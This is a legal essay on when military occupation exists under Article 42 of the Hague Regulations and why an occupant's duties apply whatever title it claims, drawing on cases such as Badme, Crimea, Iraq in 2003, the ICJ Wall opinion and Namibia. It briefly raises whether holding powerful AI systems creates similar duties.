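# Effective Control and the Duties of Occupation: Does Holding Power Create Obligations Whatever the Holder Claims?

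## What occupation is and what it requires

Military occupation is the control of territory by a foreign armed force without the consent of the territory's government. Under the law of war, the state whose forces hold the territory, called the occupying power, must keep order, respect existing laws and ensure that the population has food and medical care. These duties follow from the fact of control, though states often dispute whether such control exists.

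The border between Thailand and Cambodia is a current example. The two countries fought twice in 2025 and agreed a truce on 27 December. In DVB's *Cambodia says Thai troops still occupy civilian areas, testing December truce* (2026), Cambodia's foreign minister, Prak Sokhonn, accuses Thai troops of remaining well inside Cambodia, barricading civilian areas with barbed wire and shipping containers, and keeping up to 4,000 families from their homes. Thailand denies this. In The Nation's *Thai Army rejects Cambodia’s claim of attacks and occupation, follows agreement* (2026), the Thai side answers that its forces are where the truce allows them to be, and that this cannot be called "occupying civilian areas". Neither government's description would settle the matter in court, where judges would ask whose land it was when the fighting began, whether Cambodia agreed to the troops' presence, and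 who is in charge there now.

The dispute raises the general question of whether holding power over people creates obligations to them, whatever the holder claims to be. Governments and courts have worked out an answer for territory over a century and a half, though gaps remain. A few companies now hold the most capable AI systems and the means to train, run and change them. No treaty settles whether holding these systems creates similar duties, or what would count as holding them.

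### The text of Article 42

The definition of occupation still in force comes from Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, the rules on land warfare attached to a 1907 convention. Under this article, an occupation exists once a place is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". A second sentence limits the occupation to those areas in which the army's authority "has been established and can be exercised".

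The word "actually" is important because the French text, which is the authentic one, says *placé de fait*, or "placed in fact". Henry and Baudichau (2024), in *Le critère de l’«autorité de fait»*, conclude that the existence of an occupation does not depend on how the invader classifies it. Armies used to post proclamations telling inhabitants that they were under occupation. These gave people some certainty about their position, but they only recorded an occupation that already existed. By the same logic, denying an occupation does not prevent it. An invader can avoid becoming an occupier only by withdrawing its troops once the invasion phase is over.

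Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, takes "authority" to mean governmental functions, since occupation concerns the political direction of a place. The presence of soldiers alone therefore does not establish authority. An army is "hostile" if the territory's government has not consented to its presence, even without fighting or ill will. According to RULAC's *Military occupation*, an entry in an online database of armed conflicts, neither a government's failure to resist nor a welcome from part of the population amounts to consent.

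The second sentence of the article fixes the extent of an occupation. An army can occupy one district while still fighting for the next, and the boundary moves as it gains or loses ground. Siegrist (2011), in *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation*, notes that the article sets no minimum duration and that the area may be relatively small. Lawyers disagree more over the pairing of "established" with "can be exercised", which leaves unclear whether an army must govern or only be able to. They usually call the whole test "effective control", a phrase that, as Ferraro points out, appears in no treaty. It means that foreign troops are present without consent, the local government cannot exert its authority, and the troops can exert theirs in its place.

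### The duties

Article 43 contains the central duties. The occupying power must do everything it can to restore and maintain public order and safety, and it must respect the laws already in force unless "absolutely prevented". The first duty requires effort, not success. It is wider than the English wording suggests, since the French phrase *l'ordre et la vie publics* (public order and public life) includes the ordinary running of a community. It also covers harm done by others. When looters stripped the archaeological museum in Baghdad in April 2003, the argument over American responsibility depended largely on whether that part of the city was already under occupation. If it was, the army had a duty to try to stop them.

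The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, on the protection of civilians, contains no definition of occupation. Under its Article 154 it supplements the Hague Regulations, so courts have gone on using Article 42 to decide whether an occupation exists. Its own Article 2 makes clear that an occupation counts even if nobody resists it. The Convention's main additions, most of which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists in more detail, are that the occupying power must:

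- ensure that the population has food and medical supplies, and maintain hospitals and public health (Articles 55 and 56);
- admit relief when supplies fall short, without shedding its own responsibility (Articles 59 to 62);
- not deport inhabitants, and not move its own civilians into the territory (Article 49);
- let institutions for the care and education of children do their work (Article 50);
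- not force inhabitants into its armed forces or into work that would involve them in military operations (Article 51);
- not destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary (Article 53);
- leave the existing courts and criminal law in place, with exceptions for security, and give accused persons a fair trial (Articles 64 to 75).

The Hague Regulations are customary law, so they bind even states that never joined the 1907 treaty. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held this in 2004 when it applied the Regulations to Israel, which had not joined the treaty.

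These rules belong to *jus in bello*, the law on how those who use force must behave. A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may use force. Suppose a state repels an invasion, pursues the attacker across the border and holds a town there. Its use of force may be lawful, but it is still the occupying power in that town. An aggressor that feeds the population and keeps the courts open complies with occupation law on those points, but its use of force is still unlawful.

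### How governments arrived at the definition

Armies today have reason to deny that they occupy territory, but when governments first tried to write down a definition of occupation, invaders gained by claiming as much occupied territory as possible. Henry and Baudichau explain that before 1874 the main legal effect of occupation was to let the invader's commanders apply martial law with hardly any limits. Under the Lieber Code, the instructions that the Union army received in 1863 during the American Civil War, the mere presence of a hostile army served as a proclamation of martial law.

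At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Russia proposed a draft under which occupation would by itself have suspended the legal government's authority and replaced it with the occupying army's. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had strong reservations because the draft seemed to them to legitimise annexation in advance. The pressure for a stricter test came mainly from the small states. The president of the conference, the Russian delegate Baron Jomini, then submitted new wording that limited occupation to places where the army's authority was established and to the time during which the army could exercise it.

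Ferraro reports that almost all the delegates compared occupation with naval blockade. To close an enemy's port, a state needs ships there that can stop the traffic; an announcement is not enough. The delegates reasoned that occupation, too, had to be effective to exist, and the word "effective" in "effective control" goes back to this comparison. Because of this reasoning, most of them rejected a German proposal to delete the second paragraph of the definition. The deletion would have allowed occupation without troops on the ground. The French jurist Paul Fauchille later said that a declaration and a platoon under a lieutenant would then have been enough, and the main army could have marched on. Germany tried again in 1899, also without success.

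Governments never ratified the Brussels Declaration, but its wording survived. Its Article 1, in the English version that the Human Rights Library reproduces, is identical to the present Article 42. Articles 2 and 3 are the forerunners of Article 43, but the 1874 text let the occupant change existing laws when that was "necessary". Since 1899 the occupant has had to respect those laws unless "absolutely prevented", which leaves a commander much less room to change them.

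Between the two conferences, the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, published a rival definition in its Oxford Manual of 1880. Under Article 41, territory is occupied when its own state "has ceased, in fact, to exercise its ordinary authority" there and the invader "is alone in a position to maintain order". The Manual thus included the ousted government's loss of authority, which the Brussels text does not mention, and described the invader's control as a capacity. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 knew this wording and kept the Brussels text. Henry and Baudichau take that choice as some evidence that the drafters did not want a mere capacity to govern to be enough. The evidence is suggestive at best. The delegates may have kept the Brussels text because it was familiar and had already been negotiated once, and Jomini himself had said in 1874 that an occupation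 is real if the occupier is in a position to exercise authority.

By 1899 the delegates agreed that the rules should limit a power invaders would have anyway, without legally approving it in advance. Baron Edouard Rolin-Jaequemyns recorded this in his report to the conference. The second Hague conference, in 1907, did not change the definition of occupation. In the preamble to the 1907 convention, the parties added that they did not intend to leave unforeseen cases to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders".

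This history complicates any appeal to the drafters' intentions. The small states wanted a demanding test for occupation because occupation then exposed people to martial law and took away their right to rise in arms. Inhabitants who spontaneously took up weapons against an approaching army could claim prisoner-of-war status, but only if their territory was not yet occupied. After 1949 occupation also brought the population many protections, so the same demanding test can now leave people without them.

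### Other meanings of "effective control"

International lawyers use "effective control" in at least three settings outside occupation law, and a finding of effective control in one setting does not establish it in another. In occupation law, the phrase refers to control over territory, and whoever holds that control owes duties to the inhabitants.

In the law of state responsibility, "effective control" concerns the acts of armed groups that are not part of a state's own forces. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. This test concerns control of an operation, and a state can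 fail to meet it even while its own army occupies adjacent territory.

Whether a state must respect a human rights treaty outside its own borders is a question of jurisdiction. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), which arose from the British military presence in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that a state must secure the rights in the European Convention wherever it has effective control of an area through military action, lawful or unlawful. To assess control, the Court looks at the strength of the state's military presence and its influence over local authorities. The Court also accepted that a state can have jurisdiction without controlling territory if its agents control an individual, as when soldiers detain someone.

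The phrase also appears in debates about which regime is a country's government. Great Britain never recognised Federico Tinoco, who took power in Costa Rica in a coup in 1917 and fell two years later. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated between the two countries in 1923 and nevertheless treated the Tinoco regime as Costa Rica's government, because it had in fact controlled the country. Control gave that regime the standing to act for the state, but a foreign army never gains that standing through control, however complete.

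### Authority without ownership

An occupying power resembles a trustee in one limited sense: it has authority over something it does not own. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of war, defines occupation in *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* as a state's effective control, without consent, over territory to which it has no sovereign title. The Institut de Droit International, which later wrote the Oxford Manual, had already endorsed the principle that occupation alone confers no right of sovereignty in its 1875 comments on the Brussels text. Under Article 6 of the Manual, the occupant has only a de facto and essentially provisional power until the war ends.

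The idea is clearest in the rules on public property. Under Article 55 of the Hague Regulations, which takes over Article 7 of the Brussels text, the occupying power is only "administrator and usufructuary" of the enemy state's public buildings, land, forests and farms. A usufructuary may use another's property and keep what it yields, but must preserve the capital. An army may therefore sell the normal yearly timber from a state forest but may not clear the forest. Its power to tax is similarly limited. It may collect existing taxes, but under Article 49 it may levy further contributions only for the needs of the army or of the territory's administration.

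Whether an occupying power is truly a trustee is open to argument. A trustee normally accepts the office and serves the beneficiaries, while an occupying power has arrived without consent and may pursue its own security. It may even requisition food from the inhabitants for its own troops, provided that the needs of the civilian population are covered.

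## Why the occupant's claimed title does not matter

A state that holds foreign territory usually claims a right to be there. It may argue that the land is its own, that its war is lawful, that it has come to free the inhabitants, or that nobody else had a better right to the territory. Lawyers may need decades to settle such a claimed title, but the duties of occupation do not depend on the result. A state owes the inhabitants the duties of an occupying power if its forces have effective control of foreign territory without the consent of that territory's government.

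International courts have repeatedly ruled that a state has an occupant's duties even when it is in the right. In 2005, for instance, the International Court of Justice refused to weigh Uganda's justifications when it decided whether Ugandan forces had occupied part of Congo. The rule is less obvious for a state in the right than for an aggressor with an invented claim, which few people would excuse from feeding a town it had captured.

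### Land that the holder calls its own

In early 1998 Ethiopia ran Badme, a small town near its border with Eritrea. Nobody had ever marked the boundary there, and the two governments disagreed about where it lay. On the morning of 12 May, at least two Eritrean brigades attacked with tanks and artillery. The Ethiopian defenders, militia and some police, soon retreated, and Eritrea held the town until an Ethiopian offensive in February 1999. The peace agreement of December 2000 set up one commission to determine the boundary and another, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, to decide claims for violations of international law. In April 2002 the Boundary Commission placed Badme in Eritrea, upholding Eritrea's claim to the town.

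The Claims Commission still held Eritrea liable. It had set out the principle in its *Partial Award, Central Front, Ethiopia's Claim 2* (2004), which concerned another stretch of the border. A state that unlawfully harms people or property in territory that the other side peacefully administered before the war is responsible for that harm, wherever the boundary is later found to run. The commissioners reasoned that people in disputed areas are vulnerable, and that a dispute between governments over the status of the land should not put their protection in doubt. Making liability depend on the later boundary would also create an "ex post facto nightmare", since a 2002 ruling would have determined retroactively what soldiers were allowed to do to villagers in 1998. The commissioners found nothing in the Hague Regulations or the Fourth Geneva Convention to suggest that an army can occupy only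 territory with a clear and undisputed owner.

The Commission applied the principle to Badme itself in December 2005, when its *Partial Award, Western and Eastern Fronts, Ethiopia's Claims 1 & 3* found Eritrea liable for permitting frequent beatings, abductions and looting in the district that includes the town. About half of the people Eritrean forces had taken across the border were still unaccounted for when witnesses gave their statements. The Commission rejected other claims, including those about shelling and landmines, because Ethiopia had not proved them. Its findings for the district concern conduct that the law of war forbids almost any army, in occupied territory or elsewhere, so they do not test an occupier's more demanding duties, such as keeping hospitals and courts running.

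A separate award issued the same day, the *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum, Ethiopia's Claims 1-8* (2005), dealt with the attack. Eritrea had argued that Ethiopia was unlawfully occupying Eritrean land around Badme. The Commission held that even a valid claim gives a state no right to take territory by force, because border disputes are so common that an exception for them would leave "a large and dangerous hole" in the ban on force. Eritrea was therefore held liable both for seizing a town that was legally its own and for how its soldiers treated the people there.

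Russia makes the same kind of claim to Crimea, with a much weaker title. Its forces took control of the peninsula in February and March 2014, and it annexed Crimea on 18 March after a referendum that the UN General Assembly declared invalid. Russia has since treated Crimea as an ordinary part of its territory. In November 2016 the International Criminal Court prosecutor's office concluded that the situation amounted to a continuing occupation, and said it did not need to decide whether the original intervention had been lawful. That assessment was preliminary and not binding. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights drew a practical consequence, holding that Russia could not lawfully replace Ukrainian law in Crimea wholesale with its own.

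### Annexation and Article 47

Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, people in occupied territory keep the benefits of the Convention even if the occupying power changes their institutions or government, reaches an agreement with the local authorities, or annexes all or part of the territory. The drafters had recently seen Germany incorporate western Poland into the Reich, set up a protectorate in Bohemia and Moravia, and make arrangements with compliant governments elsewhere.

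At the main Nuremberg trial, the defence argued that the rules of occupation no longer bound Germany in countries it had completely subdued and absorbed. The judges rejected this, but only because the doctrine could not apply while an army was still in the field trying to recover the lost territory. This left unclear whether the rules would protect people whose side had no army left. Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, protection no longer depends on continued resistance.

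Annexation is invalid because of the ban on acquiring territory by force, not because of Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. On the better reading, Article 47 does ensure that people keep their protection when an annexing state imposes its citizenship on them, because that citizenship is itself a result of the annexation. The question arises because the Convention's definition of protected persons excludes nationals of the power that holds them. Russia, for example, declared permanent residents of Crimea to be Russian citizens unless they opted out within a month. If such a declaration were enough to remove protection, an annexing state could end its duties by imposing citizenship.

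An occupying power also gains no title by performing its duties. Article 4 of Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that neither occupation nor the application of the Conventions affects the legal status of the territory. The Claims Commission relied on this provision to point out that a government can respect the legal protection of people in a disputed area without weakening its claim to the area. Without that assurance, a state that believed the land was its own would have a reason to withhold protection, because compliance might look like an admission that the land was foreign.

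Eritrea could have honoured every duty of an occupier in Badme during the border war and still have won the town before the Boundary Commission. Ethiopia lost Badme even though it had administered the town for years. The Commission relied mainly on treaties about a century old, and it gave the facts of local administration considerably less weight than admissions by the two governments.

### A lawful war

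In the Hostages Trial of 1947–48, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals, mainly for crimes in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece. The prosecution argued that because Germany's wars against the two countries were aggressive, German troops had gained no rights as occupants and the inhabitants had owed them no obedience. The judges accepted for the sake of argument that the wars were criminal but rejected that conclusion. They held that international law "makes no distinction between a lawful and an unlawful occupant" with respect to the duties of occupant and population (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949).

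The reasonable principle that nobody should gain rights from a wrong supported the prosecution's position. But a law that gave an aggressor all the duties of an occupant and none of the powers would be hard to apply, because most of the duties require powers. An army cannot stop looting without the authority to arrest looters, and the judges said that a commander's power to keep order is as great as his responsibility for it.

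Treating lawful and unlawful occupants alike had harsh consequences in this case. The tribunal held that most of the partisans were unlawful fighters whom the Germans could execute after capture, and it even accepted that an occupant might kill hostages in extreme circumstances. It convicted List and most of the other defendants because they had gone far beyond those limits. A year later the Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking altogether. The tribunal's statement about lawful and unlawful occupants has held up better than much of the reasoning around it.

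An occupant has the same duties even if it is fighting a lawful war. In August 2024 Ukraine, defending itself against Russia's invasion, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region and captured the town of Sudzha. It opened a military commandant's office there to keep order and see to the residents' immediate needs, and the Ukrainian government insisted that it did not want to keep the land. Neither the justice of its defence nor its limited aims would have released Ukraine from the duties of occupation in places its forces firmly held. Sudzha was probably such a place until Russian troops retook it in March 2025. Closer to the moving front, it is doubtful that Ukraine had enough control to be an occupying power.

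No court has ruled on Kursk, so it only illustrates the rule and adds no authority to it. But Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, whose preamble requires them to apply the rules without regard to the origin of a conflict or the causes the parties espouse. The practical reason is that in nearly every war both governments maintain that they are fighting lawfully. If a lawful cause removed the duties, both armies would consider themselves exempt, and the inhabitants would have to wait for a ruling on whose cause was lawful, which might never be made.

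### Liberation

American and British leaders presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a liberation. In April General Tommy Franks, the American commander, told Iraqis that coalition forces had come as liberators, much as the British general Stanley Maude had told the people of Baghdad in 1917, at the start of an earlier occupation. On 8 May the two governments promised the UN Security Council in a joint letter that they would respect international law, but they did not call themselves occupying powers. Two weeks later, in Resolution 1483, the Council recognised that the United States and Britain had the authority, responsibilities and obligations of occupying powers, and called on everyone concerned to comply with the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations. The Council passed no judgment on the invasion, which helps to explain why France, Germany and Russia could vote for the resolution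 despite having opposed the war.

The United States and Britain accepted the label of occupying powers in Iraq as part of a political bargain, which is weaker evidence of the law than a court's judgment. In return, Security Council Resolution 1483 let them spend Iraq's oil revenue through a special fund. It also gave them a part in forming a new Iraqi government, which arguably went beyond the caretaker role that Article 43 of the Hague Regulations allows. The aim of liberation therefore had some legal effect, because the Council widened the two states' powers to serve it, but they kept all their basic duties towards the inhabitants. The Allied armies that freed Belgium in 1944 were in a different position only because the Belgian government in exile had agreed to their presence.

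### Territory without a recognised sovereign

Israel has used a more technical argument about the West Bank and Gaza, which it captured in 1967 from Jordan and Egypt respectively. Its lawyers argued that neither Jordan nor Egypt had been sovereign there, so they did not need to show that Israel was. The second paragraph of Article 2, common to all four Geneva Conventions, applies them to the occupation of "the territory of a High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined them. Hardly any state had recognised Jordan's annexation of the West Bank in 1950, and Egypt had never claimed Gaza. On this argument, if neither was sovereign, Israel had not occupied any party's territory and the Fourth Convention did not bind it there.

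Israel said it would apply the Convention's humanitarian provisions anyway, as a matter of policy. The Hague Regulations applied in any case as customary law. The main practical issue was the ban on moving an occupying power's own civilians into the territory, which is in the Convention but not in the Regulations.

The International Court of Justice considered this question when the General Assembly asked it about the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. It responded with *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body. The Court started from the first paragraph of Article 2 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which applies the Convention to any armed conflict between states that have joined it. Israel and Jordan had both joined before they went to war in 1967, so the Convention covered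 any territory either of them occupied during the fighting. The Court read the second paragraph as adding occupations that meet no armed resistance, without narrowing the first. It saw Article 47 as further evidence that the drafters wanted to protect civilians whatever the status of the territory, and it found it unnecessary to inquire into the West Bank's earlier status. The same reasoning would cover Gaza, since Egypt had also joined the Convention by 1967.

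The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli research institute, objects that the Court's history of the territory goes from the 1949 armistice to the 1967 war without mentioning Jordanian rule. Judge Pieter Kooijmans noted the gap in a separate opinion. The omission would be a serious flaw in an opinion about who owns the West Bank, but it barely weakens the reasoning on Article 2, which depends only on which states were at war.

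A stronger objection is that occupation law has traditionally preserved the rights of the ousted sovereign, and here there may have been no such sovereign. The Court answered that the drafters of the 1907 rules were concerned with the rights of the ousted state as well as the inhabitants, whereas the drafters of the 1949 rules set out to protect civilians. Civilians need that protection just as much when their sovereign is uncertain. The wording of Article 2 also matters less where the rules bind as custom. Eritrea did not join the Geneva Conventions until August 2000, near the end of its war, but the Claims Commission still applied most of their content to its earlier conduct as custom.

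### A mandate that had ended

South Africa's control of South West Africa, now Namibia, began with a legal title. After the First World War, the League of Nations entrusted the former German colony to South Africa under a mandate, an arrangement for governing a territory in the interest of its inhabitants. In 1950 South Africa argued before the International Court of Justice that the mandate had lapsed, and the Court replied that in that case South Africa's authority over the territory would have lapsed too. When the General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, South Africa denied that the Assembly had the power to do so and continued to govern the territory.

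In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the Court advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw. In paragraph 118 it said that the loss of title did not release South Africa from responsibility for how it used its powers in the meantime. A state that physically controls a territory is liable "for acts affecting other States", whether or not it is sovereign there or has good title.

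The sentence's closing words limit it to what South Africa owed other states, while the duties of occupation mostly benefit the inhabitants. A few lines earlier, the Court did say that South Africa remained accountable for violating the rights of the people of Namibia. But it did not base this accountability on physical control, and it relied on neither the Hague Regulations nor the Fourth Geneva Convention for its advice. It judged apartheid in Namibia under the UN Charter. The opinion supports a broad principle that a state must answer for what it does where it holds power. The rule that an occupant has duties whatever title it claims fits that principle well, but the Court did not decide that point in 1971.

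Because South Africa lacked title, it had to leave Namibia as well as meet the obligations of a lawful administrator. Its official acts on behalf of Namibia were invalid, and other UN members could not recognise them. The Court made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would only hurt the inhabitants. The reasoning is the same as in Article 4 of Protocol I, since a valid marriage certificate helps the couple without giving the government that issued it any claim to the land.

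### Whose territory it was before

All of these cases assume the holder is a foreign power. An army cannot occupy its own country, so somebody has to decide whose territory it is, which would be impossible under a rule that ignored title completely. When Ukrainian troops re-entered the city of Kherson in November 2022, six weeks after Russia declared it annexed, they did not become its occupiers, because Kherson was Ukrainian.

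The Claims Commission dealt with the difficulty by asking who was peacefully administering the place just before the war, rather than who lawfully owned it. Its best evidence was the line to which Ethiopian troops had to redeploy under the ceasefire of June 2000, and Badme lay on the Ethiopian side. The International Court of Justice used a similar baseline in the Wall opinion, describing the occupied area as the land east of the Green Line. This 1949 armistice line had separated Israeli from Jordanian control, and neither side had accepted it as a final boundary.

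The Commission treated Eritrea as the foreign party because Ethiopia had administered the territory before 12 May 1998, and it held Eritrea to the duties of an occupier because Eritrea controlled the territory after that date. Although both steps rely on control, the reasoning is not circular, because the control belonged to different states at different times.

The weak point is the word "peacefully". The commissioners did not explain how long an administration must last, or how it must have begun, before it counts as peaceful, even though Eritrea had argued that Ethiopia was itself occupying Badme unlawfully. If the word means only that the place was quiet, Russia's administration of an annexed town might qualify after some uneventful years, and the Ukrainian army would become an occupier when it returned. If it means that the earlier holder had not taken the place by force, then who counts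 as an occupier again depends on a question about title, though a smaller one than where exactly the boundary runs. The second meaning fits practice better. In 2020 Azerbaijan recovered districts that Armenian forces had held for more than 25 years, and few governments suggested that it was now occupying them.

Badme's later history raises the opposite difficulty. Ethiopia retook the town in 1999 and stayed after the Boundary Commission awarded it to Eritrea. RULAC's *Military occupation of Eritrea by Ethiopia* classifies this as an occupation because Ethiopian troops were there without Eritrea's consent. Yet the same entry also requires that foreign forces prevent the local government "in place at the time of invasion" from exercising its powers, and in Badme that government had been Ethiopian. The classification therefore rests on title. It is defensible because both states had agreed in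 advance that the boundary ruling would be final, and because the ruling creates duties only from its own date onwards, so nobody's past conduct is judged by a later decision.

The Claims Commission never settled the point. Eritrea complained that Ethiopia was keeping displaced people from returning to areas that the Boundary Commission had found to be Eritrean. In its *Partial Award, Western Front, Aerial Bombardment and Related Claims* (2005), the Claims Commission dismissed most of this claim for lack of jurisdiction, chiefly because the events came after the peace agreement, and dismissed the rest for lack of proof.

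The Commission also did not always follow its own test. Ethiopia accused Eritrean forces of abducting and conscripting civilians in Dalul, a district at the eastern end of the border, and Eritrea objected that these were Eritrean nationals living in Eritrean territory. Under its 2004 reasoning, the Commission could have replied that the location of the boundary was irrelevant. Instead, it held Eritrea liable because Eritrea had proved neither point, which suggests that proof might have made a difference. It makes sense for proof of nationality to matter, since a state may conscript its own citizens, but giving weight to proof of territory is hard to reconcile with the same five commissioners' decision twenty months earlier.

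## The conditions of effective control

If the reason an army gives for its presence does not matter, a court has to decide from the facts on the ground whether that army is an occupying power. Article 42 of the Hague Regulations leaves open which facts to look for. Ferraro, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross who was writing in a personal capacity, derives three conditions from it:

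1. The armed forces of a state are physically present in foreign territory without the consent of the effective local government that was in place when they invaded.
2. Their presence has made that government wholly or largely unable to exert its powers, or could do so.
3. The foreign forces are in a position to exercise authority over all or part of the territory in that government's place.

An army must meet all three conditions. In principle, the occupation ends when the army no longer meets any one of them, although lawyers disagree about armies that withdraw but keep some control. Ferraro assembled the test from court judgments, military manuals and earlier scholarship, so its authority depends on how well it matches those sources.

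### Criteria and evidence

In 1993 Bosnian Croat forces fought the Bosnian government's army for the city of Mostar and the villages around it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) later tried two Bosnian Croat commanders, Mladen Naletilić and Vinko Martinović. One charge, the destruction of property, depended on whether the area had been under occupation at the time. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Naletilic & Martinovic* (2003), a summary of the judgment, the tribunal lists five guidelines for deciding this:

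- the occupying power can put its own authority in place of the local authorities', which can no longer function publicly;
- the enemy's forces have surrendered, lost or withdrawn, though sporadic local resistance makes no difference, even when it succeeds;
- the occupying power has enough troops on the spot to make its authority felt, or can send them within a reasonable time;
- it has set up a temporary administration;
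- it has given the civilian population orders and enforced them.

The British armed forces' *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), which Ferraro quotes, has only two conditions: that the former government can no longer publicly exercise its authority in the area, and that the occupying power is in a position to substitute its own.

Ferraro points out that the tribunal's list mixes criteria, without which no occupation exists, with evidence that an army has met them. The local authorities' inability to function and the foreign army's ability to replace them are both criteria, and the British manual contains exactly this pair. Having enough troops within reach is best read as a criterion too, since it sets how much presence the law requires.

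A temporary administration is only evidence of effective control, because the amount of administration an army needs depends on what it finds. Henry and Baudichau give the example of Napoleon's armies in Spain and Russia, which had to organise everything themselves because the local administrations had failed completely. Where local officials stay in their posts and cooperate, an occupying power may need very little administration of its own. In a 1983 case about Lebanon, Israel's High Court likewise held that the Fourth Geneva Convention can apply without a military administration.

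Enforced orders are also evidence of effective control rather than a requirement for it. An army that enforces orders is able to govern, but it may be able to govern before it has given any. Lawyers still dispute whether this ability is enough (the ability test) or whether the army must actually govern (the exercise test). The defeat of the enemy's forces is also evidence rather than a requirement, since a government can lose control of a district without losing a battle there. The same guideline sets one firm limit by excluding battle areas from occupied territory.

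Neither the tribunal's list nor the British manual's mentions consent, and both presuppose a hostile army. Read literally, either list would classify an ally as an occupying power if it had agreed to run a province for a struggling government. Ferraro's first condition prevents this.

The three lists agree on most points, but they are not independent. The ICTY traces its guidelines in its notes largely to military manuals, including a British one from 1958 and an American one from 1956, and Ferraro relies on both the tribunal and the manuals. Much of the test for when armies owe these duties therefore comes from armies' own legal advisers. That is some reason to be suspicious of the test, but it also makes it hard for governments to call the test unfair. Other judges have since adopted the guidelines. Henry and Baudichau cite decisions by the International Criminal Court in 2014 and the ICTY's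 appeals chamber in 2017.

### Troops on the ground

Ferraro gives two arguments for requiring troops in the territory. The first is that under Article 42 an army must have "established" its authority before it can exercise it, and an invader establishes authority by sending in troops. The second is that an army cannot keep order in a town, requisition supplies or maintain hospitals from across a border, and the law would lose its practical effect if it imposed these duties on states that could not perform them.

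Two European judgments of June 2015 support the requirement, though one supports it less than lawyers often assume. The applicants in *Chiragov and Others v. Armenia* (2015) had fled Lachin, an Azerbaijani district between Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh, when Armenian forces captured it in 1992. Surveying international law, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that occupation is inconceivable without "boots on the ground" and that a naval or air blockade is not enough. It cited expert opinion, including a report Ferraro himself had edited for the Red Cross on meetings of experts, so the passage adds little independent support to his test.

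The passage also does not appear to have affected the outcome. Judge Ineta Ziemele, who partly dissented, complained that the Court never returned to the Hague Regulations in its own assessment. The Court held Armenia responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights because its military support had been decisive and its forces were highly integrated with those of Nagorno-Karabakh. The Court did not settle how many Armenian soldiers were there. Armenia admitted to at most 1,500 conscripts, while one independent analyst had put the number at 10,000.

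Presence mattered more in *Sargsyan v. Azerbaijan*, which the Court decided on the same day. An Armenian refugee wanted access to his home in Gulistan, a village on the front line inside Azerbaijan, and Azerbaijan argued that it did not really control the village. According to the summary in Lexploria, a legal database, the village and the Azerbaijani positions were on the north bank of a river and the Nagorno-Karabakh positions were on the south bank. Nobody alleged that Nagorno-Karabakh had troops in the village. The Court concluded that Gulistan was not under foreign occupation, which would have required foreign troops there, and that Azerbaijan remained responsible for it. The requirement of presence left no gap in responsibility in this case, because it determined which of two governments had to answer to the refugee.

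An occupying power can control an area from a few strategic positions if it can send troops from them to any part of the area within a reasonable time. None of the manuals or judgments specifies a number of hours or soldiers. Under the American manual, the necessary force depends on the terrain, the population density and the strength of resistance. Henry and Baudichau add that a remote, sparsely populated region needs fewer troops if nobody there resists. A battalion with helicopters might therefore hold a desert province but could not hold a hostile city of a million people.

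The main objection to requiring presence is that Article 42 does not expressly mention it. Henry and Baudichau regard authority as a relation between parties and see no reason in principle why it could not exist at a distance. They imagine a state that combines hostile use of information technology, autonomous weapons and the constant threat of massive bombing to make a territory's authorities follow its every instruction. They do not say this has happened, and they think it is too early for a definite answer.

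Ferraro's argument from the duties does not fully answer this objection, because a distant power that could not police the streets itself could still order obedient local authorities to do so. His textual argument is stronger, because it is doubtful that threats alone "establish" authority in a place. For now, the requirement rests mainly on how lawyers and governments have always understood occupation, and on the need to distinguish an occupying power from a state that is merely much stronger than its neighbour.

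### A government that cannot govern

Local officials such as mayors, judges and waterworks engineers often go on working after a foreign army arrives. Some lawyers hold that there is no occupation unless the foreign army alone holds authority, but Ferraro considers this too strict. Several articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention assume that local authorities still exist. Under Article 56, for example, the occupying power maintains hospitals in cooperation with them.

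Ferraro focuses on how the foreign army and the local government share authority. He calls the sharing vertical when local officials work under the army and within limits that it sets. A mayor may collect taxes and run the schools, but only because the commander allows it and could stop it. Israel's Supreme Court has similarly held that a military force may leave some areas of administration to officials of the former government without losing effective control. Sharing is horizontal when the local government competes with the army for power. If the mayor still collects taxes after the commander has tried to stop it, the army's control is in doubt.

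The two situations can look identical from outside, with the same officials in the same offices. They differ in what would happen if the commander withdrew permission, and a court may have little evidence of that when no commander has tried. The British manual and Ferraro's test can also give different answers here. The manual requires that the former government has already lost the ability to exercise authority in public. Ferraro's test requires only that the foreign army could take that ability away, so an army cannot avoid its duties by leaving a compliant government in office.

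Armed resistance can make it unclear whether an occupier still has effective control. In the Hostages Trial, the American tribunal at Nuremberg had to decide whether Yugoslavia and Greece were still under German occupation even though partisans had held parts of both countries at various times. It found that they were, because the partisans' control was only temporary and German forces could have retaken any area whenever they chose. The tribunal thus gave more weight to the German army's ability to retake territory than to who held it at a given time.

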